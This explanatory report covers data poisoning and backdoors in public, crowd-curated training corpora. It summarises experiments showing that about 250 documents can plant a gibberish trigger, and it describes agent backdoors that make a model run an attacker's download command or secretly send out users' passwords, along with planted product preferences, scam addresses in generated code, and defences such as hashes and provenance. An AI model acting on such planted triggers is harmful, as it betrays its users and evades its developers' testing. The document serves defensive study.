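# Defending Crowd-Curated Public Training Data Against Poisoning and Backdoors

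## What is a crowd-curated training corpus, and what counts as poisoning it?

A crowd-curated training corpus is public training data that many people write, edit, label or upload, and the developer who trains an AI model on it does not know these contributors. Wikipedia is a familiar example. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting the next piece of text across enormous amounts of such material. No company could commission that much writing, so developers use what the public has already produced. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, lists archived web pages, open code repositories and digitised books as the usual sources.

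Most contributors mean no harm, and many never think about AI. But a sentence that anyone adds to a public page may end up in a training set months later. Someone who wants to change what a model does can contribute on the same terms as everyone else. Security researchers call contributing for this purpose data poisoning.

### From a contribution to a trained model

Seven steps separate a stranger's edit from a finished model, and no single party controls all of them. In the table, "curator" means the person or organisation that assembles, maintains and publishes a corpus.

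| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Someone edits an article, posts a page, uploads code or rates an answer | The contributor, subject to the site's moderators |
| Collection | A program copies the content | The curator |
| Cleaning | Programs drop duplicates, spam and poor text | The curator, and often the developer again |
| Publication | The corpus goes online, as files or as a list of web addresses | The curator |
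| Download | The developer fetches the data, often with a third party's tool | The developer; for a list of addresses, also whoever owns each site that day |
| Pretraining | The model learns general patterns from the bulk of the data | The developer |
| Post-training | The model learns to answer questions and carry out tasks | The developer, and whoever wrote the examples |

Few developers publish enough for an outsider to follow this whole route, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 language models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, drew a pretraining mix of about 6 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) from a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text. After pretraining, they trained the models on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on long documents.

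Post-training had three parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives rewards when it succeeds. Training the larger reasoning model took about 56 days in total, roughly 47 of them before post-training began.

Public contributions can also enter in the late stages of training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a fine-tuning set of 200,000 conversations, 50,000 of which concern resolving issues on GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. The prompts contain the issue text and material from the code repository. Human feedback is another entry point. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work on attacks against AI published by the US standards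 agency NIST, notes that developers may deliberately gather fine-tuning and feedback data from large numbers of people. Fine-tuning and feedback sets are much smaller than a pretraining corpus, so one contribution makes up a larger share of them.

Developers also reuse each other's corpora. Soofi S, a German and English model, got most of its pretraining data from collections that others had published, including NVIDIA's Nemotron datasets, the Olmo team's Dolma 3 and FineWiki, a Wikipedia collection. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that outsiders could rebuild about 99% of the mixture from public sources. This is good for transparency, but it also means that a planted document one curator misses can reach models whose developers never looked at the original site.

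### The main kinds of corpus

Wikipedia is an example of an edited reference work, in which volunteers write and correct the same articles. Developers normally train on a downloaded snapshot, a fixed copy that Wikipedia exports at regular intervals, rather than on the live site. If a volunteer reverses a bad edit an hour after the export program copied the article, the bad edit stays in that snapshot for everyone who uses it.

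A web crawl is a much larger snapshot, with no editors and too many pages for anyone to read. Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation, runs a program that archives web pages, and it publishes the results most months. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the month's archive holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, collected between 7 and 20 August. About 0.7 billion of the addresses had never appeared in an earlier crawl.

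An index dataset is a list of web addresses whose contents each user downloads separately. LAION-5B, a dataset for training image models, pairs five billion image addresses with captions. The images themselves would fill several hundred terabytes. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) explain that curators publish lists for reasons including storage, privacy and copyright. The captions are fixed in the list, but the owner of each address chooses which picture to serve on the day of the download, which may be years after the curator looked.

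A cryptographic hash can close that gap. It is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and changing any part of the file, even one pixel, changes the fingerprint. If the curator publishes a hash for every image, users can recalculate the hashes after downloading and discard any images that don't match. A match shows that the file is the same one the curator saw, but not that it was harmless at the time.

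Collections of public code draw largely on GitHub. A well-known example is The Stack, which the BigCode research project assembled from openly licensed repositories. Each repository's owners decide what goes into it, but the repositories have no common editor.

The last category is examples that volunteers write or rate for the purpose of training. For OpenAssistant Conversations, published in 2023, volunteers wrote both sides of imagined chats with an assistant and scored one another's messages. A person can alter this kind of corpus just by voting, so such projects have to guard against sham accounts, which one actor runs to pose as several people (the research literature calls them Sybil accounts).

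### Poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how the resulting model behaves. Vassilev and colleagues define it as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. The word "adversary" limits the term to people who work against the curator and the model's users, usually by deceiving them. Common Crawl itself has told businesses that their content must be in AI training data if customers are to keep finding them. A firm that follows this advice with an accurate product page is not poisoning the corpus, even though it literally fits the first definition. Whether self-serving pages that are slanted but not false count as poisoning will remain a matter of judgement.

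Some poisoning changes a model's answers on one subject or makes the model worse in general. Other poisoning plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a word, a string of characters or a situation. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of an image model that assigns the attacker's chosen label when an image contains a small square of white pixels. The model works normally without the square, so ordinary tests are likely to miss the backdoor because testers have no reason to include the trigger.

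The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the model does what the attacker wanted. It depends on the rule for counting a success, and a rule that accepts any odd output will give a higher rate than one that requires a specific sentence. The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the training set, and it depends on whether documents or tokens are counted. If 1,000 documents in a million are poisoned and each is a tenth as long as the average clean one, the poisoning rate is 0.1% of documents but only about 0.01% of tokens.

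Honest error differs from poisoning in intent, and usually in effect. Neural networks tolerate a lot of random mislabelling, as Carlini and colleagues note, but a tiny amount of adversarial data can be enough to cause a mistake the attacker chose. A plausible reason is that random errors largely cancel out, while poisoned examples all push the model toward the same mistake.

Vandalism is deliberate, but it is aimed at readers rather than models. Wikipedia volunteers undo it within a few minutes on average, but some still ends up in snapshots. A curator who finds an altered sentence in a snapshot often cannot tell whether the editor was vandalising the page, made a mistake or meant to change a model's behaviour. Defences therefore have to rely on the data's content and origin.

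Prompt injection happens after training. The attacker places instructions in text that a finished model reads while it works, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them instead of its operator's instructions. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish the two attacks by what the attacker controls, which is part of the training data in poisoning and a resource that the model consults at run time in prompt injection. The same text can be used for both attacks. Common Crawl examined 584,107 files from its July 2026 crawl that site owners had written for AI systems, and found prompt injections in a few. Those files are now in an archive that developers use for training.

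### The hot-dog article

Planted pages that a chatbot finds by live search cause the most confusion about what counts as poisoning. In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, spent 20 minutes writing a page for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that Google and ChatGPT were presenting the false claims as fact within 24 hours. Anthropic's chatbot Claude did not repeat them.

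Many readers took this for an attack on training data. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier (2026) reprinted part of Germain's account and commented that such poisoning requires only creating a website. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* blamed companies that appear to scrape the web and feed the results into their models without vetting them.

The timing fits that explanation poorly. Common Crawl released its August 2026 archive four days after fetching the last page, so a new page would be unlikely to reach even a public crawl within a day, and Olmo 3 took 56 days to train. A company could run a short extra round of training much faster than that, so the timing alone does not rule the explanation out. The changes in the chatbots' answers are better evidence. When Germain added a line to the page stating that it was not satire, the chatbots took the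 claim more seriously for a while. Gizmodo soon found that Google's summary no longer named him and ChatGPT, when pressed, linked to his page and dismissed it as a joke or misinformation. Answers that follow a web page this closely almost certainly come from a system that is reading the page.

The companies' products work this way. Google describes its AI search features as a form of retrieval-augmented generation. The system fetches current pages from the search index, and the model composes an answer from them. ChatGPT can also search. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) reports a test in which ChatGPT correctly described an event from two days earlier, although *Wired* had just said that the version's training data ended in September 2024. Landymore's *It’s Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People* reports that Germain, who chose a subject the training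 data did not cover, gave the same explanation.

So the hot-dog article was not data poisoning. It was closer to search spam aimed at AI answers. Google's spam policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI responses, a clarification that PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates to 15 May 2026. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. This works because the falsehood is in a page, and the answer can change once the search system stops retrieving that page. Deleting the page does not change a model that has already learned the falsehood in training.

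A case from June 2026 is harder to classify. Members of a Reddit group named r/poisonai spread invented news stories, and DuckDuckGo's AI search feature then falsely reported that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an entry in an international incident database, attributes the error to "poisoned training or input data", without specifying which. The group's name suggests the intent that the definition requires. But because the product was a search feature, it more likely retrieved the posts live than learned them in training, in which case this was not data poisoning either. It would become data poisoning if a developer later trained a model on those posts.

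### What a defender may want

Defenders of a corpus can pursue four aims, and a measure that helps with one may not help with another. The first aim is to keep poison out of the corpus. Measures for this include published hashes, human review of contributions and careful timing of snapshots. Curators and site moderators do most of this work.

Another aim is to find poison already in the corpus, using filters or anomaly detectors. Vassilev and colleagues warn that this may be very difficult in a large corpus. False positives, harmless items that a filter or reviewer wrongly flags, add to the difficulty. A filter that misjudged one harmless page in a thousand would produce about two million false positives in a single monthly crawl, too many to check by hand.

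A developer may instead accept that some poison will get through and try to limit its effect. One way is to watch for triggers while the model is in use. Another is to design the surrounding software to treat the model as untrustworthy, for example by checking any command the model outputs before running it. This second approach helps even when nobody knows what the poison is.

The remaining aim is to trace poison and remove it. Tracing depends on provenance, a record of where a piece of data came from, who contributed it and what was done to it. Once the poison is traced, deleting it from the corpus is simple, but removing its influence from a model already trained on it, known as machine unlearning, is harder. The exact method retrains the model without the bad data, either from the beginning or from a saved intermediate version. For a page that entered early in pretraining, this could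 mean repeating most of the 47 days that Ettinger and colleagues needed. Approximate methods instead adjust the finished model's parameters, which takes far less computation but gives a weaker guarantee that the data's influence is gone.

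## How much poisoned data does it take to change a model?

About 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model of up to 13 billion parameters. More harmful behaviour seems to need much more poisoned data, and the published experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones.

Researchers used to think about poisoning as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and poisoned 0.1% of those tokens, or 100 million. The same share of Olmo 3's pretraining mix would be 6 billion tokens. If an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage, large training sets would offer some protection just by being large.

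### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their training sets grew. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using a given amount of computation well. The smallest model therefore trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

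The backdoor was harmless because its trigger was only meant to make the model produce gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, a score that is high when a language model assigns low probability to the tokens in a text. A perplexity of 100 corresponds to an average probability of about 1% per token. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

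With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The backdoor therefore still worked when the poisoning rate was about 22 times lower. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published charts showing that the effect appears abruptly, after a model has trained on somewhere between 100 and 250 of the poisoned documents.

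The earlier experiments fit this threshold fairly well. Zhang and colleagues also planted a gibberish backdoor, at progressively lower rates. It clearly worked at 0.001% of tokens (1 million tokens) and above, but not at 0.0001% (100,000 tokens).

### Count or proportion?

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours and at other stages of training. They took a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open research models, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the training examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack succeeded about equally often in runs that had covered the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the share.

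Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples required changed little as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The team also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to push the success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

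In an equation that the researchers fitted to the Llama results, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples would dilute the poison so little that an attacker would need only three or four more poisoned examples. The researchers warn that other equations could fit the same points, so this one is better read as an illustration than as a law.

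One likely reason clean data dilutes the poison so little is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so nothing in them contradicts the planted association. Another, which Souly and colleagues suggest, is that larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the extra clean text.

The number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as the amount of clean data changes, but it still depends on how the developer trains the model. When the team varied the learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the model, the number needed for GPT-3.5 Turbo ranged from 20 to 90. The number also seems to depend on the behaviour being implanted. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to work as an agent, which carries out tasks by running commands and using software tools. Their backdoor made the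 agent secretly send out the user's passwords and keys. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and did so often only with about 1,000 or more.

The outcome of those runs tracked the number of poisoned examples and showed no steady relationship with their share of the data, although the number of clean examples varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181. Chance also had a large effect near the threshold, where four runs with identical data ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%. The share did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored agents also misbehaved without the trigger, which a developer could catch in ordinary testing.

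The rule has at least one clear exception. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), the success of a planted attitude followed the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number. Proportion is also the natural measure for some kinds of harm. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied general damage rather than a backdoor. They trained pairs of models, one on clean data and one on data with a share of its tokens corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law, C × ε^a, where ε is the fraction of tokens poisoned and C and a are fitted constants. They prove that a would normally be 2 in a sufficiently smooth model, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The fitted exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time, which they attribute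 to rare examples that account for an unusually large share of what a model learns.

So a large corpus dilutes damage to a model's overall quality, but it protects much less against backdoors, at least for the simple behaviours in these experiments.

### What further clean training does

If the clean data that developers use in later stages of training wiped out backdoors, poisoned web pages would matter less.

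Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakens backdoors, but at very different speeds. They trained Pythia models that had been backdoored to switch to German for at least 1,700 more steps on clean text, and the backdoor's success rate declined slowly from nearly 100%. The speed depended on how the poisoned examples had been distributed, but the researchers had only three such comparisons, so they draw no conclusion about why. In another run, they poisoned five batches near the end of Pythia's 143,000-batch training and then finished the training on clean text. The backdoor faded quickly at first, then more and more slowly, and still partly worked at the end. These tests were short, though, since 1,700 steps is only a little over 1% of a full Pythia run.

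Fine-tuning erased more of the poisoning's effect. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

Training directly against the planted behaviour worked best. The team gave the German-switching models questions in German with answers in English. For Pythia, 2,000 of these examples reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 were enough to bring it below 30%. But the researchers knew which behaviour they were trying to remove. A developer who doesn't know what someone has planted can't write examples against it, though ordinary safety training may happen to cover it.

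Later training on clean data sometimes removes a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues put their models through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning on clean data, and a backdoor meant to make the models comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference tuning also deactivated a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning. In both cases the clean data included examples of refusing harmful requests. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, backdoors that made models produce gibberish or repeat confidential instructions survived the same post-training, as did a planted preference for certain products and false facts, which needed no trigger. Clean training seems to correct mainly the behaviour it covers.

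### A backdoor in an agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining data alone could make an agent run a stranger's program on the user's computer, which would be a serious security problem rather than a nuisance like a chatbot's gibberish. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the design of Alibaba's open Qwen3 family and 100 billion tokens of web text, of which they poisoned 0.1%, or 100 million tokens. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

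The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that downloads and executes a program from the attacker's server. The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. An ordinary-string trigger is text that can occur naturally in a user's request, in this case a file path containing a particular company's name. A rare-string trigger is an unusual string of characters that the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page.

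In the main results, a test prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the malicious command. The share of individual attempts that succeed, reported in the appendix, is much lower.

| Trigger and counting rule | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string, any of 32 attempts | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary string, single attempt | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
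| Rare string, any of 32 attempts | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, single attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues argue that the 32-attempt rule is justified because a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for judging the risk to a company with thousands of users. The single-attempt figure is the right measure of the risk in any one encounter, and it allows a fairer comparison with other studies.

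Comparing the results under the two rules shows that the rare-string backdoor's successes cluster on a small group of prompts. If every attempt on every prompt had the same chance p = 1.8% of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^32, or about 44%. The researchers observed 10.5%, so on most prompts the backdoor failed in all 32 attempts.

Post-training did almost nothing to remove the ordinary-string backdoor. At 4 billion parameters, the 32-attempt rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues suggest that training on clean data taught the agent to use its tools but did not correct the association it had learned in pretraining. Ordinary testing would not have found the backdoor. Before post-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard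 benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Without the trigger, the finished agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

These figures come from the more effective of two styles of poisoned document. With the other style, the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 3.2% for the ordinary string and 0.0% for the rare one, even with 32 attempts. The results also vary a lot between runs. Each figure in the table is an average of three runs, which ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% for the ordinary string at 1.7 billion parameters.

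The researchers then tried less poison, using the rare string and a single run at each level. At 0.0005% of tokens, or 500,000 tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, but in only 0.07% of single attempts (about 22 of 32,000). With 20 times as much poison, the 32-attempt rate was lower, at 0.8%, which the researchers attributed to chance. The finished agent never produced the command in any of the five runs with 250 poisoned documents, across the three model sizes.

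### A preference that faded

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted an opinion that needed no trigger, instead of a backdoor. They trained five models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text containing a small amount of material that favoured one company or product over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then gave each model matching pairs of sentences, one favouring each side, and recorded how often it assigned the higher probability to the sentence on the poison's side.

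Before any post-training, poisoning 0.1% of tokens moved this score by 18 to 21 percentage points at every model size. The 1.3-billion-parameter model went from 52.5% to 71.5%. Supervised instruction tuning on clean conversations then removed most of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. After this tuning, the 1.3-billion-parameter model still differed from a clean model by 2.6 points, and by 2.3 points when only 0.001% of tokens were poisoned. The test used only 20 held-out questions for each of three pairs of rivals, so differences this small may be mostly noise.

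Graf and colleagues kept the poisoning rate fixed while the training sets grew with the models, at about 40 tokens per parameter, so larger models received more poisoned tokens. Comparing token counts instead of rates gives more support to the idea that the absolute amount of poison matters, at least before instruction tuning. The 65-million-parameter model shifted by 9.5 points with about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted by 11.2 points with about 520,000, even though its poisoning rate was a tenth as high.

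It also makes the fading harder to explain, because the largest model received 20 times as much poisoned data as the smallest and still kept less of the effect.

### Why the results differ

The table below shows the main pretraining results on a common scale. The figures for Graf and colleagues are percentage-point differences from a clean model.

| Experiment | Model size | Poisoned tokens | Share of tokens | Planted behaviour | Result |
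|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Gibberish | Succeeded, before post-training |
| Zhang and colleagues | Up to 7 billion | 1 million | 0.001% | Gibberish | Survived post-training |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | 500,000 | 0.0005% | Running a command (rare string) | 0.07% of single attempts, after post-training |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | 100 million | 0.1% | Running a command (rare string) | 1.8% of single attempts, after post-training |
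| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | 100 million | 0.1% | Running a command (ordinary string) | 50.9% of single attempts, after post-training |
| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 520,000 | 0.001% | Preference | 11.2 points before instruction tuning, 2.3 after |
| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 52 million | 0.1% | Preference | 19.0 points before instruction tuning, 2.6 after |

The type of behaviour probably explains the largest gap. Roughly half a million poisoned tokens reliably produced gibberish but almost never produced a malicious command. To produce gibberish, a model needs to do little more than abandon normal text, whereas a working command requires an exact string in the right place, in a format the model is first trained on after pretraining. Post-training seems a less likely explanation. It came between the poisoning and the test in the agent experiment but not in the 250-document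 one, yet the gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues survived post-training with only about twice as many tokens.

The amount of poison matters too, and document counts can misrepresent it. Hu and colleagues failed in five runs to backdoor an agent with 250 documents, but their documents averaged about 200 tokens, against about 1,680 in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. The failed runs therefore contained around 50,000 poisoned tokens, an eighth of the amount that produced gibberish, so we can't conclude from them that 250 documents are too few. A fair test of the 250-document figure for agents would need longer documents or more of them.

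The measures also differ in how strict they are. Any kind of gibberish counts as success under a perplexity threshold, and the preference test registers a small change in probability that a user might never notice. The agent test requires one specific action, so a backdoor could shift probabilities considerably and still score zero.

The findings on model size are the hardest to reconcile. Souly and colleagues found that size made no clear difference to the number of poisoned documents required. In the agent experiments, larger models were more vulnerable, while in the preference experiments they lost more of the effect after instruction tuning. Differences in experimental design may explain part of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues trained all three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, so the smallest model got about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest only 25. Their results therefore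 can't separate the effect of size from the effect of fewer training tokens per parameter. They also did single runs with 50,000 poisoned documents in which the training set grew with the model. In those runs, the rare string showed no consistent trend with size, with 32-attempt success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest.

A trigger may also help a behaviour to last. Clean conversations contain no trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to one. Instruction tuning is more likely to erase a general preference, because it changes how the model answers all kinds of questions. But Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear effect of size. The fading that Graf and colleagues observed may therefore depend on their particular instruction tuning, or on the small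 size of their models.

### What nobody knows yet

The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of experiments on frontier-size models. The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments has 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Olmo 3, which is far from the largest model, trained on about 23 times as much text. If the same 420,000 tokens were enough to poison it, the poisoning rate would be about 0.000007%. No experiment has tested a rate close to that low. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but they extrapolate from three sizes, the largest of which is small by current standards.

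The other large gap in the evidence concerns complex behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the 250-document result concerns gibberish output and does not prove that so few documents could make a frontier model steal data. Even the agent backdoor was a fixed command. Hu and colleagues did not test whether poisoned pretraining data could teach an agent to adapt its attack to the computer it is running on, or to write code with subtle security holes suited to each project. Such security holes would be especially worrying because coding agents are widely used and a reviewer could easily take the holes for honest mistakes.

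Souly and colleagues also did not put their gibberish models through realistic post-training, although Hu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such backdoors survive it. Hu and colleagues say it is also unknown what happens to planted behaviour when a developer adds a stage of high-quality data after pretraining, as the Olmo team did. All of these experiments put the poison directly into the training set, whereas a real attacker would first have to get it there. Graf and colleagues estimate that most planted comments would be lost before reaching it.

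Large developers could answer some of these questions. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several rates, and check which still work in the finished model.

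## Has anyone poisoned public training data in practice?

People have tried to poison public training data, but no publicly known case proves that anyone has succeeded. Proving success would require showing that someone planted bad data in order to change a model, that a developer trained on it, and that the model behaved differently as a result. Experimenters can check all of this because they plant the poison and train the model themselves. In real cases, the people who post the data rarely explain their aims, and most developers don't publish what they trained on.

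### A search for tampered images

Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks in 2022. They had found that anyone could buy expired web domains listed in an index dataset and replace the images there, a weakness that had existed for years. Such an attack would leave a recognisable pattern, in which the domain has changed hands since the dataset's release and now serves different images.

The researchers began with Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, because they had copies of the original pictures. Among the domains that hosted more than ten images, only one fit the pattern. Its new owner was a domain squatter, someone who buys lapsed addresses for profit, and every request for an image returned an advertisement. A stricter comparison using cryptographic hashes flagged two more domains, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had let a registration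 lapse and re-encoded the images.

The researchers then checked LAION-400M, a dataset of 408 million images. By August 2022, nine months after its release, about 183 million of the images, almost half, had changed by a fairly sensitive measure. The team inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none looked malicious. Because ordinary changes to websites had altered so many images, a defender who treated every changed image as suspicious would have had an enormous number of false positives.

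This result is reassuring, but it is four years old and covers only two image datasets and one attack method. An attacker who changed a few pictures on a domain outside the sample would have gone undetected.

### Scam addresses in generated code

For text, there is strong evidence that harmful web content reaches production models, but not that anyone planted it for that purpose. In *Scam2Prompt*, published at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recommend fraudulent websites when programmers ask for ordinary help. They had language models turn the text of each of 28,570 pages from known scam sites into programming tasks that a developer might set. The study covered subjects where scams are common, such as flight booking, coupons and digital currencies.

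The team gave more than 265,000 of these tasks to four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and checked the web addresses in the resulting code with three scam-detection services. On average, 4.24% of the programs contained an address that at least one service flagged.

The researchers then built a harder test from 1,377 prompts that had led all four models to produce scam addresses. Seven other models released in 2025 produced malicious code on 12.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 47.3% (DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1) of these prompts. About a quarter of the prompts name a scam site, so a model could have copied the address, but excluding those prompts barely changes the range, to 13.8% to 48.8%. Gemini's rate is low largely because it declined 40% of the requests. Of the programs it did write, 22% contained a scam address, compared with 25% for GPT-5.

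None of these percentages estimates how often programmers receive scam addresses in everyday work. The original tasks came from scam pages. The harder test kept only prompts that had already produced scam addresses, so Chen and colleagues call it a stress test.

The models had no web search during the main tests, so they must have learned the addresses in training or made them up. Models do make up addresses. Rashid (2025), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, reports that the security company Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 well-known brands. Of the 97 domains they suggested, 28 were unregistered or inactive. If a scammer later registered one of these, a detector would flag it even though it had never been in the training data. This may explain some of the results in *Scam2Prompt*, but most of the flagged domains were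 already on published scam lists, which fits learning from training data better.

Even so, a model can absorb a scam address without the scammer having meant to poison it. A fake ticket site makes money by fooling its visitors, whether or not an AI company's crawler also copies the page. The audit started from model outputs, so it can't reveal what the scammers intended. Chen and colleagues sensibly call what they found "existing contamination".

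Contamination can still harm the person who runs the code, and common safety filters missed most of the malicious code. OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of the 3,452 malicious outputs the researchers gave it, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%. When the researchers let GPT-4o search the web and told it to check every address, its rate of malicious code fell from 50% to 29%. They recommend checking addresses against scam lists before the user sees the code, which would help regardless of how the addresses got into the model.

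### The fake projects on GitHub

One scam may have partly targeted AI models. Rashid describes a fake programming interface that impersonated a service for Solana, a blockchain used for trading cryptocurrency. Developers who included it in their software sent payments to the attacker. To promote it, the attacker published tutorials, forum answers and dozens of GitHub repositories from several fake accounts with profile pictures, biographies and a believable coding history.

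Netcraft believes these accounts "were crafted to be indexed by AI training pipelines". Netcraft sells services for detecting and removing fraudulent sites, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, and the evidence it published also fits a simpler explanation, that the accounts were meant to deceive human programmers. Profile pictures and biographies make an account look trustworthy to people, and building up a credible contributor over time is a familiar technique in attacks on open-source software, including the xz backdoor of 2024.

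Netcraft found at least five victims who had copied the malicious code into their own public projects, some of which showed signs of AI coding tools. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier victim who certainly got the code from an AI system. In November 2024, this user asked ChatGPT for a script to buy tokens on a legitimate Solana trading platform that had no official programming interface. ChatGPT wrote a script that sent the private key for the user's cryptocurrency wallet to the same fraudulent service. The user spent several rounds fixing errors in the script with ChatGPT's help, then ran it and lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes.

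This case comes closest to a complete chain from planted material to real harm. But ChatGPT could already search the web by then, so the loss alone doesn't prove the model learned the address in training. Even if it did, the scammer may have been targeting only people.

### Poison Fountain and Nightshade

Some campaigns openly aim to damage AI models. Poison Fountain, launched in early January 2026, gives website owners faulty material to hide in their pages, where AI companies' crawlers may collect it. According to Futurism, the material is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The project's organizers write on its website, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". One insider told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

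There is no public evidence that a developer trained on this material or that it made any model worse. Futurism questioned how many websites would take part and whether companies could easily filter out the faulty code. General damage is also hard to cause because it depends on the poisoned share of the corpus, as Halder and colleagues found. The project would therefore need a large amount of faulty code relative to all the working code on the web.

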